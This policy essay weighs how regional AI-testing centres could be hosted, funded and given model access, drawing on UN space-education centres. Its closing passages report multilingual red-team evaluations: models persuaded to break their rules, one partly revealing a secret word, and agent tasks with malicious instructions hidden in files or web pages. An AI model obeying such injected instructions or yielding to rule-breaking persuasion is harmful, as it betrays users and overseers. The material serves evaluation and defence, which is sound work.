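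However, North and South Korea have both been members of the Indian centre in Dehradun since the 1990s. They could share it because India had no part in their dispute. A host can evidently provide neutral ground for other countries' disputes much more easily than for its own.

The Chinese centre has "Asia and the Pacific" in its name, but six of its ten members are in Africa or Latin America. Of the ten, Algeria also belongs to the Moroccan centre, Brazil hosts part of another, and only Indonesia was also on the Indian centre's board in 2014. Governments seem to choose a centre based on what the host offers and how well they get on with it, as well as on location.

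Chinese institutions control much of the centre's work. According to RCSSTEAP, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology leads the centre, the national space agency guides its operations, and Beihang University hosts it. The director answers to the governing board, which had met six times by September 2025. Since 2015, more than 140 Chinese experts have lectured there, along with more than 30 from abroad.

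A Russian proposal would have tied a centre even more closely to its host. The head of Roscosmos, the state space corporation, announced the plan in 2018, and a UN evaluation mission reached a positive conclusion in August 2021. *Centre for Space Science and Technology Education in the Eurasian Region* (Porvatov, 2022) described a group of Russian campuses under Roscosmos's own academy. Russian embassies would help review scholarship applications, and universities and the Russian science ministry would choose the students together.

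Porvatov, who directed the academy, gave this presentation on 10 February 2022, while the centre was still waiting for a government directive that would let it sign an affiliation agreement with the UN. Russia invaded Ukraine two weeks later. The centre later advertised a course at Samara University starting that October, according to CSSTEEAR's *Contribution of the Russian Federation to the Capacity Building in GNSS*, but it is not one of the six affiliated centres today. The war may well be the reason, although Jordan's case shows that a centre can stall for years without a war. In either case, a centre that depends on one state can be disrupted by that state's later actions.

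### The network with no host

States in central and south-eastern Europe proposed a network instead of choosing a host. Under the 1996 proposal, Bulgaria, Greece, Hungary, Poland, Romania, Slovakia and Turkey would each contribute their own institutions. This suited countries that already had experienced space scientists, and none of them had to send its students to a rival country.

Experts from the seven countries met in Vienna in 1996 and 1997, and a UN mission then studied the technical requirements. In October 1999, national coordinators met in Sofia and agreed that their chairman would circulate a draft agreement for comment. Hungary then proposed a regional centre for space geodesy, which uses satellites to measure the Earth's shape and the position of points on it. Poland proposed three studies, including one on estimating drought risk.

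The network seems to have faded away after that. The United Nations did not mention it in the 2002 report that counted Jordan's centre as established. UNOOSA's *Activities and Status of the Regional Centres* (2012) includes Europe among the regions where the UN had wanted to set up centres, but lists neither a European centre nor the network. The network still has an entry in a yearbook of international organisations, UIA's *Network of Space Science and Technology Education and Research Institutions*, but the two past events it records are not evidence that anyone is running the network now.

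Its members had little to lose by letting it lapse, since no building or teaching post seems to have depended on it and every institution could carry on with its own work. They may also have stopped needing it, because six of the seven countries are now in the European Union, whose research programmes give their universities many other ways to work together.

The Global Network of Centres has much the same design but has moved faster. It had a signed framework in under two years, whereas the Europeans were still drafting theirs after three. But it could fade in the same way if its members only exchange course places and attend meetings. A shared set of private test questions, which no member could easily replace, would give them a stronger reason to stay.

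### Surviving and serving a region

All six space centres attended a UN meeting in June 2024, and both Brazil and Mexico sent representatives. According to UN-SPIDER's *UNOOSA Meeting with Regional Centres for Space Science and Technology Education*, they discussed how to update their courses and cooperate more closely. The Indian centre was then 28 years old, and the youngest, in China, was nine. Few projects that begin with donors and workshops last so long, and the centres have lasted mainly because of their hosts.

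But the Jordanian case suggests that a centre can survive mainly because it is useful at home. The head of Jordan's mapping agency also runs the regional centre. Brigadier General Awni Khasawneh held both posts in 2019, according to The Jordan Times' *Jordan heads meetings of working group ‘Space 2030’* (2019), and Brigadier Muammar Haddadin held both in February 2026, according to Petra's *Jordan Participates in UN Scientific, Technical Subcommittee* (2026).

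The centre has also taken on much national work. It has organised star nights, astronomy competitions for schools and observations of the new moon in Ramadan, and it hosts the Jordanian Astronomical Society. In 2018, Jordan set up a national committee on the sustainability of space activities under the centre.

Yet RCSSTEWA's regional board does have a real role. It met only four times between 2012 and 2018, but according to the centre, the board appointed Haddadin in 2022. Petra reported that representatives of at least 11 of the 13 founding states attended the board's meeting in December 2025 and backed joint training with universities in the member countries.

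The national work may even protect the regional work, because a Jordanian minister who has to defend the centre's budget can cite what it does for Jordanian schoolchildren as well as for students from Yemen. But national work takes staff time away from regional work, and a host that provides most of the staff will usually decide how they divide their time.

An AI centre's board could check each year whether the centre was serving the region by counting the teachers and students from outside the host country and recording who had requested each test. If the host's own ministries had requested nine of that year's ten tests, the centre would in practice be a national institute. It might be a very good one, but the other members should know that it was mainly serving the host.

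### What an AI host would need

India gave its centre experienced teachers, equipment in daily use and a single government department in charge. The countries most likely to host an AI centre could provide only some of these.

IIT Madras comes closest to the space institutes in Dehradun and Ahmedabad. It has a responsible-AI centre, plenty of computer scientists and students who speak many Indian languages. It could lend a regional centre part of its staff, as those institutes did. But India's space scientists were already producing satellite maps and other results that government departments used, while the professors in Madras mostly teach and do research. They would need to do some regular testing for a regulator before they could teach others how to do it.

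Fudan University also has the staff, and its AI governance centre already trains officials from developing countries. Beihang's record suggests that a Chinese university can open a centre quickly and keep it going. Fudan's weakness as a host would be a lack of trust from others.

Riyadh could afford buildings, computing power and visiting experts, but a host cannot quickly buy a team of evaluators who have worked together for several years. Visiting experts can teach an excellent course, but they will take much of what they know with them when their contracts end.

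A centre in Nairobi looks most like Nigeria's in 1998, because it would start with only a few specialists. However, Kenyans have used mobile money since 2007, so local banks, phone companies and police know a lot about how thieves steal it. That knowledge could help the fraud test described earlier more than another dozen programmers would. Kenya's membership of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes would also help.

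A small staff is less of a problem in AI testing than it was in remote sensing. A space centre needed lecturers in several subjects, workstations and preferably its own receiving station. AI evaluators can rent computing power by the hour, and a team of ten good evaluators would be strong by the standards of most governments. A centre in Nairobi could therefore start testing with a staff too small for a space centre, as long as it did not also commit to teaching thirty students a year.

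In the 1990s, the UN's inspectors judged potential hosts mainly by their institutions and their offers. Inspectors for an AI centre could also set a practical exam, giving each candidate the same open-weight model, the same risk to test for and six weeks to report. They would learn more from comparing the reports than from touring laboratories. A candidate that did badly could still become a host later, but it should build a team before admitting students.

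### Why testing needs a more neutral host

A host country's loyalties do only limited harm to a centre's teaching. A lecturer in Ahmedabad may prefer examples from Indian satellites, but students can use the same methods on French and American images. If a student's crop map looks wrong, someone can visit the field to check it.

The users of a safety test usually can't check the result themselves. A central bank, for example, asks for a test because it can't run one itself, so it has to trust whoever does. The result is of little use to the bank if it suspects that the testers wanted a particular answer.

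Several of the likely hosts have a stake in the systems a centre would test. Saudi Arabia's state-owned company Humain develops Arabic language models. Researchers at Fudan released the chatbot MOSS in 2023, and AI4Bharat, a laboratory at IIT Madras, builds models for Indian languages. A host government may also have bought a system for its own ministries, or be promoting a national company's products abroad.

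Suppose Jordan's education ministry asks a centre in Riyadh to compare two Arabic tutoring systems, one of them made by a Saudi state company. The centre could favour the Saudi system without falsifying anything. It could test for risks that the system handles well, score its vague answers as refusals, or delay the report until the company had fixed the worst faults. Each decision could pass as reasonable professional judgement, so the ministry would find it hard to object. The ministry might also doubt an accurate finding that the Saudi system was safer.

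Developers might have a different worry, that the host's security services or local competitors would obtain what an evaluator learns about a model's safeguards. A thorough test produces a list of ways around them, and the evaluator may also see how they work. An American AI company would probably hesitate to give an unreleased model to a centre directed by a brigadier, even though a brigadier running a mapping agency would be unremarkable in many countries.

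How much a host's reputation matters depends on the model being tested. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes the choice many countries face between proprietary American systems and open-weight Chinese ones. Anyone can download the Chinese models, so the host's reputation makes little difference to testing them. But a centre in Shanghai would find it harder than one in Nairobi or Madras to get an American company's permission to study its model more closely.

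The example of the two Koreas suggests choosing a host that has no stake in the system under test. Kenya has few companies that build large models, so Nairobi would be a fairly neutral place to compare a Saudi AI tutor with an American one. It would be less neutral if the American company were about to build a data centre in Kenya. A centre that tests many kinds of system will eventually have to test one that its host has a stake in.

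### How to limit the host's influence

The best reply to this objection is that rules can take many important decisions away from the host. A governing board could decide which risks to test for and how to score the results before a test began, and require the centre to publish the results by a fixed date, whatever they were. Member states could also appoint a director from outside the host country.

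The board could not supervise the test, because a test may take only a few weeks and the board of China's space centre has met about once every two years. A small technical panel would have to supervise it instead, with most of its members from other countries and the power to see every answer and score. The space centres' advisory committees are a precedent, but the panel would need to meet far more often than China's committee, which had met three times in nearly eleven years.

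Publishing the methods would also help, because outsiders need to read a scoring rule to criticise it. Questions still in use have to stay private, but a centre could publish its rules and a few retired questions, then let a second centre in another country repeat part of the test.

Suppose the centre in Riyadh reports that a Saudi chatbot gave harmful help on 4 of 200 requests, or 2 per cent. IIT Madras then picks 40 of those requests at random and repeats them in the same way, for about a fifth of the original cost. If 2 per cent is right, Madras should find about one failure. If it found six or more, which would happen by chance roughly once in 7,000 tries, the two centres would have to compare their scoring and find out why they disagreed.

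This kind of check needs several hosts with a common method. Chatham House recommends that small coalitions of countries agree on common ways to evaluate AI, chiefly to spare developers the cost of repeated certification. The same agreement would let one host check another's work. Chatham House thinks countries could have the basics in place by 2027, including shared terms, comparable categories of risk and evaluation methods that work in several languages. Rival governments may find it easier to agree on these technical matters than on most things.

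If Riyadh and Madras always checked each other's tests, each would still have a reason to be lenient with the other. The network could choose the second centre by lot, excluding any whose host had a stake in the system. With only two or three capable centres, that might leave none eligible, which is a good reason to help Nairobi build a team even if Madras could do the work sooner.

A testing network would also need a few paid staff to hold the questions, run the draw and press late centres for their reports. The European network relied on national coordinators and a chairman who circulated a draft, which would not be enough here. The staff's office would need a host too. The Fudan centre has led the planning of the AI network's interim secretariat. That is fine while the members mainly share courses, but if they start testing one another's models, the secretariat should move to a country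 that builds few models itself.

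## Does the UN's name bring lasting money?

The staff of that office would need salaries every year, and a country that builds few AI models may not be able to afford them on its own. With this sort of problem in mind, the General Assembly predicted in 1995 that affiliation to the UN would help the space centres attract donors. Since then the UN's name has brought the centres modest help with particular costs, such as air fares, and their hosts have had to find most of the remaining money.

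### Who pays for the space centres

India's Department of Space met most of the Indian centre's costs, according to *Centre for Space Science and Technology Education in Asia and the Pacific* (2007), an article from APRSAF, a forum of the region's space agencies. The Department lent its institutes, equipment and scientists, and paid for most of the travel grants, tuition fees and student scholarships. The other funders the article names are India's finance and foreign ministries, UNOOSA, UNESCO, and the UN's economic commission for Asia and the Pacific.

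Every funder on that list was part of the host government or the UN. The list includes no foreign government, company or foundation, though a Dutch institute attended board meetings as an observer. The article may have left out smaller donors, and it gives no amounts. But this centre was the best equipped of them all and had been open for more than eleven years, so it should have had the best chance of attracting outside donors through the UN's name.

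UNOOSA contributed towards air tickets for foreign students at the Nigerian centre, so the centre's full scholarships did not have to cover all their travel. If fifteen foreign students a year each needed a $1,000 ticket, the total would be $15,000, less than the $20,000 salary of the regulator's evaluator in the earlier example. A student's attendance could still depend on this money, because a forester in Lusaka with a scholarship to study in Ile-Ife might be unable to go if the ministry wouldn't buy the ticket.

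In July 1999, governments at a UN space conference in Vienna called for action to ensure "sustainable funding mechanisms" for the centres, as the United Nations recorded in 2002. The General Assembly endorsed the call on 6 December 1999, four years after it had predicted that affiliation would attract donors.

When the directors met fifteen years later, in June 2014, some still reported financial difficulties, and the directors agreed that the centres needed new ways of raising money. The Nigerian centre described its difficulties as constant. It told UNOOSA that a shortage of funds had "drastically affected" its infrastructure and held back its work. Fourteen years after its first course, it was still hoping to set up a facility to receive satellite images for teaching and research.

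The Nigerian centre kept teaching despite the shortage. The previous year it had started a diploma course in satellite navigation and master's programmes with a university in Akure. A lecturer can teach the physics of remote sensing with old images and computers, and students will learn most of what they need. AI evaluators are in a worse position, because a team that can't pay for access to the latest models can only test older ones.

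The directors also called UNOOSA's support, including its financial contribution, crucial to the centres. They said this at a meeting UNOOSA had organised, so some politeness is likely. But they may well have been right about the money, because hosts tend to fund their own staff and buildings more readily than flights for people from other countries.

The UN's name may do more to preserve the host government's funding than to attract other funders. A finance minister who wants to close a national training institute has to face its staff, but closing a regional centre also means explaining the decision to the UN and a dozen or more member states. This would help explain why all six centres were still sending representatives to UN meetings in 2024. But India's own space institutes have lasted without the UN's name, so it is hard to tell how much of a centre's survival is due to the name and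 how much to a strong host.

### UNESCO's category 2 centres

UNESCO has lent its name to many more institutions on similar terms. The host country of a category 2 centre, such as ICAIRE in Riyadh, is responsible for most of its funding. UNESCO offers advice and contacts but has no general duty to fund the centre. Their agreement runs for a fixed number of years and can be renewed only after a review of the centre's work and management.

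The fixed term is a good idea. A donor learns more from the UN's name if a centre can lose it, and a host that wants to keep the name has a reason to fix problems before the reviewers arrive. Reviewers of an AI centre could check how many months of salaries and computing it had secured, and who had promised to pay for the next year.

But a good review doesn't guarantee a centre funding. ICAIRE looks financially secure mainly because Saudi Arabia can afford to support it, and it would probably look just as secure without its UNESCO affiliation. A centre in a poorer country could pass every review and still lose funding if its host ran short of money.

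### A Global Fund for AI

The UN hopes to do better for AI than it did for space by creating a fund as well as a network. In the 2025 United Nations financing report, António Guterres proposed a Global Fund for AI with an initial $1 billion to $3 billion. The money would give countries minimum AI capacity, which he defined as some skilled people, computing power, data and models, a national strategy, and partners abroad.

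Guterres sorted countries into five tiers, from those with almost no AI capacity to those that develop leading models. The fund would focus on the bottom two tiers, where private investors expect too little return. Governments and foundations would provide most of the money. Independent experts would assess proposals, and a committee of donors, UN bodies and recipients would guide the spending.

He also suggested several less usual ways to raise money:

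- Technology platforms could donate 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions.
- Cryptocurrency exchanges could make similar small donations.
- Donor governments could promise payments over 10 to 20 years, and investors could buy bonds backed by those promises, so that the fund could spend the money early.
- Creditors could cancel part of a country's debt if it spent the same amount on AI capacity.

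The percentages in the first idea are so small that, to raise $3 billion in a year, the platforms would have to include $6 trillion of transactions at the higher rate, or $30 trillion at the lower one. Guterres compared the scheme with an airline ticket charge that has raised more than $2.5 billion for Unitaid, a global health agency, since 2006. That took nearly two decades and is still less than the top of the range he proposed for the AI fund. Airlines also had to collect the charge in the countries that adopted it, whereas a technology company could decline to donate.

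The bonds have worked well for vaccines. Donors' long-term promises allowed Gavi, an international vaccine alliance, to nearly double its funding in its first five years. Getting money early suits vaccination because a child vaccinated today stays protected for years. But evaluators need about the same amount every year, so a bond would suit a testing team badly. The team would do better if donors made the same 20-year promise and paid the money in yearly instalments.

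The fund would also be temporary. Guterres wanted it to spend quickly, move a first group of countries up a tier in two to four years, and close once it had met its goals. That makes sense for a fund that buys computers and trains officials, because the countries should then find it easier to borrow from development banks. But evaluators hired with its money in the first year could lose their salaries in the fifth, after they had become good at the job.

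### What donors have promised so far

In New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres set the target at $3 billion (*Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*). He said this was less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue. That is true of the largest companies, but it doesn't give them a reason to pay.

In July, the fund was still a proposal. In the United Nations' *Media stakeout* (2026), a Swiss journalist at a Geneva press conference noted that Guterres had promised that morning to send the General Assembly his recommendations for the fund. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asked governments to establish "the proposed Global Fund on AI" in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). The Dialogue's two chairs called for "sustained investment", according to the UN Innovation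 Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. A year after the financing report, no government or company appeared to have pledged money to the fund.

A UN tracking page, *Objective 5.9*, nevertheless marks its financing milestone as completed. This is accurate because member states had asked the Secretary-General only for a report on the options. Since the milestone could be met without any money arriving, a centre's founders have good reason to ask when it will arrive, just as they would ask when a centre first held a course.

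Guterres told a conference in Shanghai on 17 July that many developing countries were receiving "just a trickle" of the private investment in AI (Karim, 2026, *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens*). But in September the Gates Foundation pledged $1 billion to improve access to AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality*). That is a third of the UN fund's target, but the pledge was the foundation's own initiative, not a contribution to the fund.

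UN agencies may have more success when they work with a bank. The UN Development Programme and the African Development Bank launched their AI 10 Billion Initiative in Nairobi in February 2026. In October, a UN delegation spent three days at the bank's headquarters in Abidjan to move the initiative from launch to delivery, according to UNDP (2026). A development bank can lend far more than most donors will give, but it usually requires repayment. Safety tests are often useful because they prevent fraud, and that brings in no revenue to repay a loan.

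### The UN's existing digital fund

The UN already has a smaller fund for digital projects, which gives some idea of how much money the UN's name can attract. The Digital Cooperation Fund opened in 2023 to pay for work in areas including AI governance, public digital systems and open-source software. By March 2026, donors had committed a total of $8.6 million, according to the fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026). The Global Fund for AI would need about 350 times as much.

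The donors are nine governments, including those of Germany, Singapore and Saudi Arabia, and three philanthropic organisations. This is a respectable list for a new fund, and it includes countries that do not often pay for the same things. But all twelve had joined by October 2024, and the fund gained no new donor in the next year and a half, which makes it an uncertain source of money for salaries.

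A regional centre could not count on money from the Digital Cooperation Fund. Outside organisations can join the fund's projects if they bring their own resources, but they receive no money or supplies from the UN bodies taking part and have no say in the project's decisions. Joining would therefore give a centre a UN partner but add to its expenses.

ODET, the UN office that supports the Global Network of Centres, had "only a handful of posts secured" and relied heavily on voluntary funding, according to Tech Policy Press. In his financing report, Guterres acknowledged "growing fiscal pressures" across the international system. ODET will therefore find it hard to subsidise the network's centres, and may ask the same foreign ministries and foundations for money as the centres do.

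### Would the fund pay for safety testing?

In New Delhi, Guterres listed the fund's purposes as skills, data, affordable computing power and "inclusive ecosystems", without naming safety testing. His longer description of the minimum capacity, in the 2025 United Nations report, includes the technical conditions for "safe experimentation with AI" and help for regulators who need to write rules.

A country could make a good case that a testing team fits this description, since evaluators are skilled people and regulators need their results. Annalena Baerbock, the General Assembly's president, gave that case some support at the press conference in July, when she said countries needed sustained investment in their capacity to "shape, evaluate, and deploy AI". Testing would therefore probably be eligible, but it would have to compete with data centres and mass training courses, which are easier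 to publicise.

The South Centre asked for institutions able to "test, evaluate and verify AI systems", which is very close to lasting evaluation capacity. But when it came to the Global Fund, it asked for money for AI infrastructure. A government could support both requests and still spend everything it received on infrastructure.

A regional centre would face another obstacle because the fund would mainly support countries in the bottom two tiers. The financing report recommends that the least prepared countries start by setting up a national AI centre, and India and Saudi Arabia are well past that stage. A centre in Madras might therefore have to persuade Nepal or Myanmar to include its tests in their applications.

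That might be a good arrangement, because those countries would choose and pay for the tests they wanted. The sums could be large enough to pay for testing. The UN counts 92 countries as least developed, landlocked or small island states. If the fund raised only $1 billion and divided it equally among them over four years, each would get about $2.7 million a year. A country could spend a twentieth of that on testing and the rest on computers and training.

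Guterres also suggested that companies give computing credits and training in return for access to new markets and skilled people. This could suit a university building a crop disease model, but it suits evaluators less well because the donor would often be the company whose model they were testing. Tech Policy Press argued that any new funding scheme must prevent conflicts of interest. For a testing team, the simplest rule is to accept a company's credits only when an independent body hands them out and the company cannot withdraw them after a bad result.

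### The yearly cost of a 15-person team

Fifteen people could test the AI systems that a region's banks, ministries and hospitals use. Suppose ten are evaluators and engineers earning $60,000 a year, three are fraud or language specialists earning $40,000, and two are administrators earning $25,000. The evaluators would earn three times the local regulator's salary used earlier, but much less than a foreign company might offer. With 20 per cent added for pensions and insurance, the total pay bill would be $924,000 a year.

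The cost of running the models depends on what the team tests. Stanford's HELM evaluation is a useful guide to the cost of question-and-answer tests. Four evaluations of that size would cost just under $100,000 each, or about $386,000 a year.

Long tests in which a model uses software tools cost more. Testing ten models on 50 such tasks, with five attempts at each task, would take 2,500 runs. At $20 a run, this would cost $50,000, or $200,000 a year if the team did it four times.

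People also have to score the answers. The Hausa fraud test took two reviewers about 83 hours each, which would cost about $2,500 at $15 an hour. Testing four models in five languages twice a year would require 40 tests of that size, and the reviewers would cost about $100,000.

| Item | Yearly cost (US dollars) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for 15 people | 924,000 | Assumed salaries, plus 20 per cent |
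| Access to closed models | 152,000 | Four times HELM's $38,001 |
| Computing for open models | 234,000 | Four times HELM's 19,500 chip hours, at $3 an hour |
| Long tests with software tools | 200,000 | 10,000 runs at an assumed $20 |
| Local-language reviewers | 100,000 | 40 tests at $2,500 |
| Security | 150,000 | Assumed: a sealed-off network, locked rooms and a yearly outside inspection |
| Travel and technical panel | 90,000 | Assumed |
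| Premises | 100,000 | Assumed |
| Total | 1,950,000 | |

The total of $1.95 million is just under the $2 million that India initially set aside for its trust and safety work. It is 28 per cent of Brazil's allocation and 3 per cent of the British institute's. A team with so much less money than the British institute can test whether a chatbot's safeguards fail in Hausa, but it should leave most research on the most dangerous abilities of the newest models to others.

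The assumptions about salaries and the price of the long tests could be badly wrong. If all fifteen people earned $100,000, the total would rise to $2.83 million. The price of the long tests is even less certain, because a model may work on one task for an hour or for several days. At $200 a run, these tests would cost $2 million, more than everything else combined. The team could reduce that cost by saving the long tests for models that a government was about to buy.

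### If the host gives only premises and salaries

A host that pays for premises and salaries covers the great majority of a school's costs, but it would leave others to find $926,000 a year, or 47 per cent of the budget, for this team.

Even that assumes the host pays competitive salaries. A government might instead pay on its ordinary civil service scale, and if all fifteen people earned $20,000, the pay bill would be only $360,000. Someone else would have to top up the salaries by $564,000 a year, or the best evaluators would leave.

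| What the host provides | Host's yearly cost (US dollars) | Left for others to find |
|---|---|---|
| Premises only | 100,000 | 1,850,000 |
| Premises and civil service salaries | 460,000 | 1,490,000 |
| Premises and competitive salaries | 1,024,000 | 926,000 |

A funding shortfall would not close the centre at once. With about $200,000 in outside funding, the team could still run one evaluation the size of HELM each year and pay the reviewers for its 40 language tests. It would have to give up the long tests, most of its security and the visits by foreign experts who check its methods. With no outside funding, it would still have fifteen salaried evaluators, but they could do very little evaluation. They would probably start teaching, because that needs only a room and teachers.

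The space centre in Nigeria could offer scholarships but struggled to pay for equipment. Salaries are the easiest cost for a host government to justify, because they go to its own citizens and the finance ministry already knows how to pay them. The government can much more easily postpone paying a bill in dollars from an American AI company.

### Finding the other $926,000

Research grants are the most obvious source of money, and African groups are already winning them without the UN's name. The Global Center on AI Governance, with a team of 13, is setting up an African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security with the University of Cape Town. Canada and Britain support the hub with a multi-year grant, according to the center's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026). The hub is the twelfth laboratory in the two countries' African AI programme and the first to work on policy and governance, according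 to IDRC, the Canadian agency that co-funds it.

These grants are useful but small compared with the funding gap. The Canadian agency offered 1 million Canadian dollars over three years for research on AI's social and economic effects in Africa, in a call circulated by the University of Cape Town. At 70 US cents to the Canadian dollar, that is about $233,000 a year. The team would need four such grants at once and would have to replace them all every three years, so its senior staff would spend a good part of their time writing applications.

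Donors return to groups they know. Open AIR, a research network on innovation and intellectual property, won 750,000 Canadian dollars for work on AI and intellectual property law in Africa while it already had a grant from the same agency. A new centre has no such record, so the UN's name could help it most with its first grant. By the time it seeks a third, funders can judge it by its work under the first two.

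Research groups in this field also work with technology companies. The Global Center on AI Governance lists projects with Google on data protection and cloud policy, and with Meta on aligning AI rules across Africa, the Middle East and Turkey. This is normal for a policy institute. A team that has to decide whether a Google or Meta model is safe enough for a central bank should turn such money down, even though these companies are among the few organisations that could easily cover the whole funding gap.

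The member states could also share the cost. The Indian centre's board had 16 members in 2014. If an AI centre also had 16 and the 15 besides the host split the $926,000 equally, each would pay about $62,000 a year. Indonesia could afford that. Nauru, which also sat on the board, has about 12,000 people and would pay around $5 per person, so the members would need to scale contributions to national income. They would also need a rule for members that stopped paying, such as putting their requests for tests at the back of the queue.

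The centre could also charge for its work. Spread over 40 tests, $926,000 comes to about $23,000 a test. A central bank could probably pay that for a test related to mobile-money fraud, and would be more likely to read the results if it had paid for them. But a team that depends on fees will be tempted to give clients the results they want. This risk is lowest when the client is a regulator, higher when it is a ministry seeking reassurance about a system it has already bought, and highest when it is the system's developer.

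The steadiest source of money may be the fees that many regulators already collect from the banks or telephone companies they supervise. These companies use the AI systems that most need testing. If ten regulators in a region each collected about $93,000 more a year, they would cover the whole funding gap. The money would not depend on whether a particular test went well for the companies, and it would come from institutions that could act on the results. Lawmakers in some countries might have to approve the charge, and the companies would object.

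In 1995 the General Assembly wanted the space centres to be affiliated with the UN as early as possible, to attract donors. The UN could instead withhold its name from an AI centre until the host, the member states or the regulators had signed agreements to cover five years of salaries, computing, model access and security. Some hosts would withdraw, which would show the UN which ones had been relying on donors to pay for everything except the building.

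## Could a regional centre get models to test and keep its methods current?

An agreement to pay for five years of model access is of little use if developers won't provide it. The space centres had an easier start, because most weather satellites broadcast their images free to anyone with a modest ground station. Some schools were already using the images by 1998. The United Nations thought the main obstacle was that most scientists and teachers didn't know the data were free, which a short course could fix.

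AI developers have good reasons not to follow this example. A satellite broadcast costs the same however many people receive it, and a forecaster in Lusaka who uses it doesn't disadvantage one in Washington. But each answer from an AI model uses computing power, and a rival with a copy of the model could sell it. Some secrecy also protects the public, because anyone with a copy can try to remove the safeguards through further training. Companies therefore keep their strongest models on their own computers and sell access to them, though they never release some models at all.

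### Four levels of access

Evaluators can work with a model in roughly four ways, and each supports different conclusions.

| Access | What it can show | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the product behaves now, with the company's filters | Almost anyone who can pay, where the company offers the service |
| Open weights | How the same model behaves on repeated tests, and what it can do without its safeguards | Anyone with enough computing power |
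| Testing before release | Whether the developer should repair, restrict or delay a model | Evaluators chosen by the developer |
| Internal data | How people misuse the model, whether the developer's own test reports are complete, and how unreleased models behave | Very few outsiders, usually on private terms |

An evaluator with a customer's access can prove that a chatbot fails but can hardly ever prove that it is safe. Suppose a team sends 1,000 different fraud requests in Hausa and the chatbot refuses them all. The true failure rate for similar requests could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, so a gang that sent 10,000 might get 30 useful replies. The gang may also find a way of asking that the team didn't think of.

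Open weights let a team investigate a model's failures much more thoroughly, but only in that model. If an open-weight model helps with scams in Hausa, the team has good reason to test a closed model for the same weakness, but can't assume it will be there.

Developers decide who gets the other two levels. In late 2024, for example, the British and American institutes tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. By contrast, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and found none with documented access to a proprietary model before its release or to a proprietary model's internal workings. An African team may have got such access since, but outsiders cannot compile a complete list because the contracts are usually private.

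Adan and colleagues point out that the projects' evidence therefore came after developers had decided to release their models. If a model could help someone build a weapon, a warning after release may be too late. The delay matters less to a central bank deciding whether to let its customers use a chatbot that is already on sale, and the bank can often learn enough from a test through the public interface.

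Unlike the model's developer, a buyer can also offer evaluators access to the complete system in which the model is used. A bank's chatbot, for example, combines a model with the bank's instructions, a connection to customer records and perhaps the power to move money. Singapore's AI safety institute has published advice on testing such systems, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The bank could let a regional centre test the whole system on invented customer accounts and, subject to privacy law, read past conversations. The centre would need the bank's permission for most of this, and the model's developer might have little say.

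### What the Paris Call promises

On 9 November 2026, governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, and invites others to join. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments as of the next day, including Sierra Leone, the only one from Africa. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed, but Google, Meta and the Chinese developers are on neither list.

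The developers promised to "support the evaluation of models by qualified independent evaluators", but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in ways that fit their existing practices and arrangements. Nobody defined "qualified", so a company that already works with the British institute could keep this promise without answering any request from a centre in Nairobi. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Call lacks enforcement power.

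A regional centre might gain more from the signatories' agreement, in the same declaration, to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a public repository that could hold testing methods, benchmarks and results. If they do, a centre in Accra could download the methods of much richer institutes, much as meteorologists there receive weather images. It would still have to write its own private test questions, since developers can also read a public repository.

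The signatories also want to deal with people who remove the safeguards from open-weight models, while keeping the benefits of open release for research. Regional centres have a strong interest in how governments balance these aims, because if new rules led developers to stop publishing weights, the centres would lose the only models they can study closely without anyone's permission.

### Three joint tests, and Kenya's part in them

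The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has published three joint tests, which give the best idea of what a centre with language experts and little else might do. (The network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in late 2025.)

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | One open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B | Two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | One closed and one open-weight model, both unnamed |
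| Languages | 14 in one part of the test | 10 | 9 |
| Subject | General abilities | Safeguards against harmful requests | AI agents, including fraud and leaks of private data |
| Main testers | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore | Singapore and Britain |
| Kenya's documented part | None | Scored and analysed Kiswahili answers | Wrote fraud tasks, translated, scored answers |

The second test is the closest to the Hausa fraud test. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) started with 699 English prompts covering privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to talk a model out of its rules. The institutes produced more than 6,000 new translations. Singapore's staff ran the tests in all ten languages, and each institute then had people score the answers in its own languages. Japan and Australia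 also ran some of the tests.

On average, the reviewers found 85 per cent of one model's answers acceptable and 74 per cent of the other's. The results in every language were within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English result. The safeguards were weakest against prompts meant to persuade the models to break their rules. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half of these prompts.

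The Kenyan reviewers found answers that mixed Kiswahili with English, and others that gave part of the harmful information before refusing. In one case the model said it wouldn't reveal a secret word and then revealed part of it. The two models differed by up to 31 percentage points in Kiswahili, depending on the kind of harm. A Kenyan ministry might therefore gain more by picking the right model than by waiting for every developer to improve its model's Kiswahili.

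These results have wide margins of error. Vij and colleagues based them on one run per language, and most languages had only a few reviewers. Both models were also small by the standards of 2025, and newer ones may do much better.

The third test covered AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks on fraud and leaks of private information, in English and eight other languages. Some tasks were plainly criminal, while others were harmless but had a malicious instruction hidden in a file or web page that the agent would read. Kenya's institute wrote ten new fraud tasks, some on phishing and impersonation, along with the simulated tools for them.

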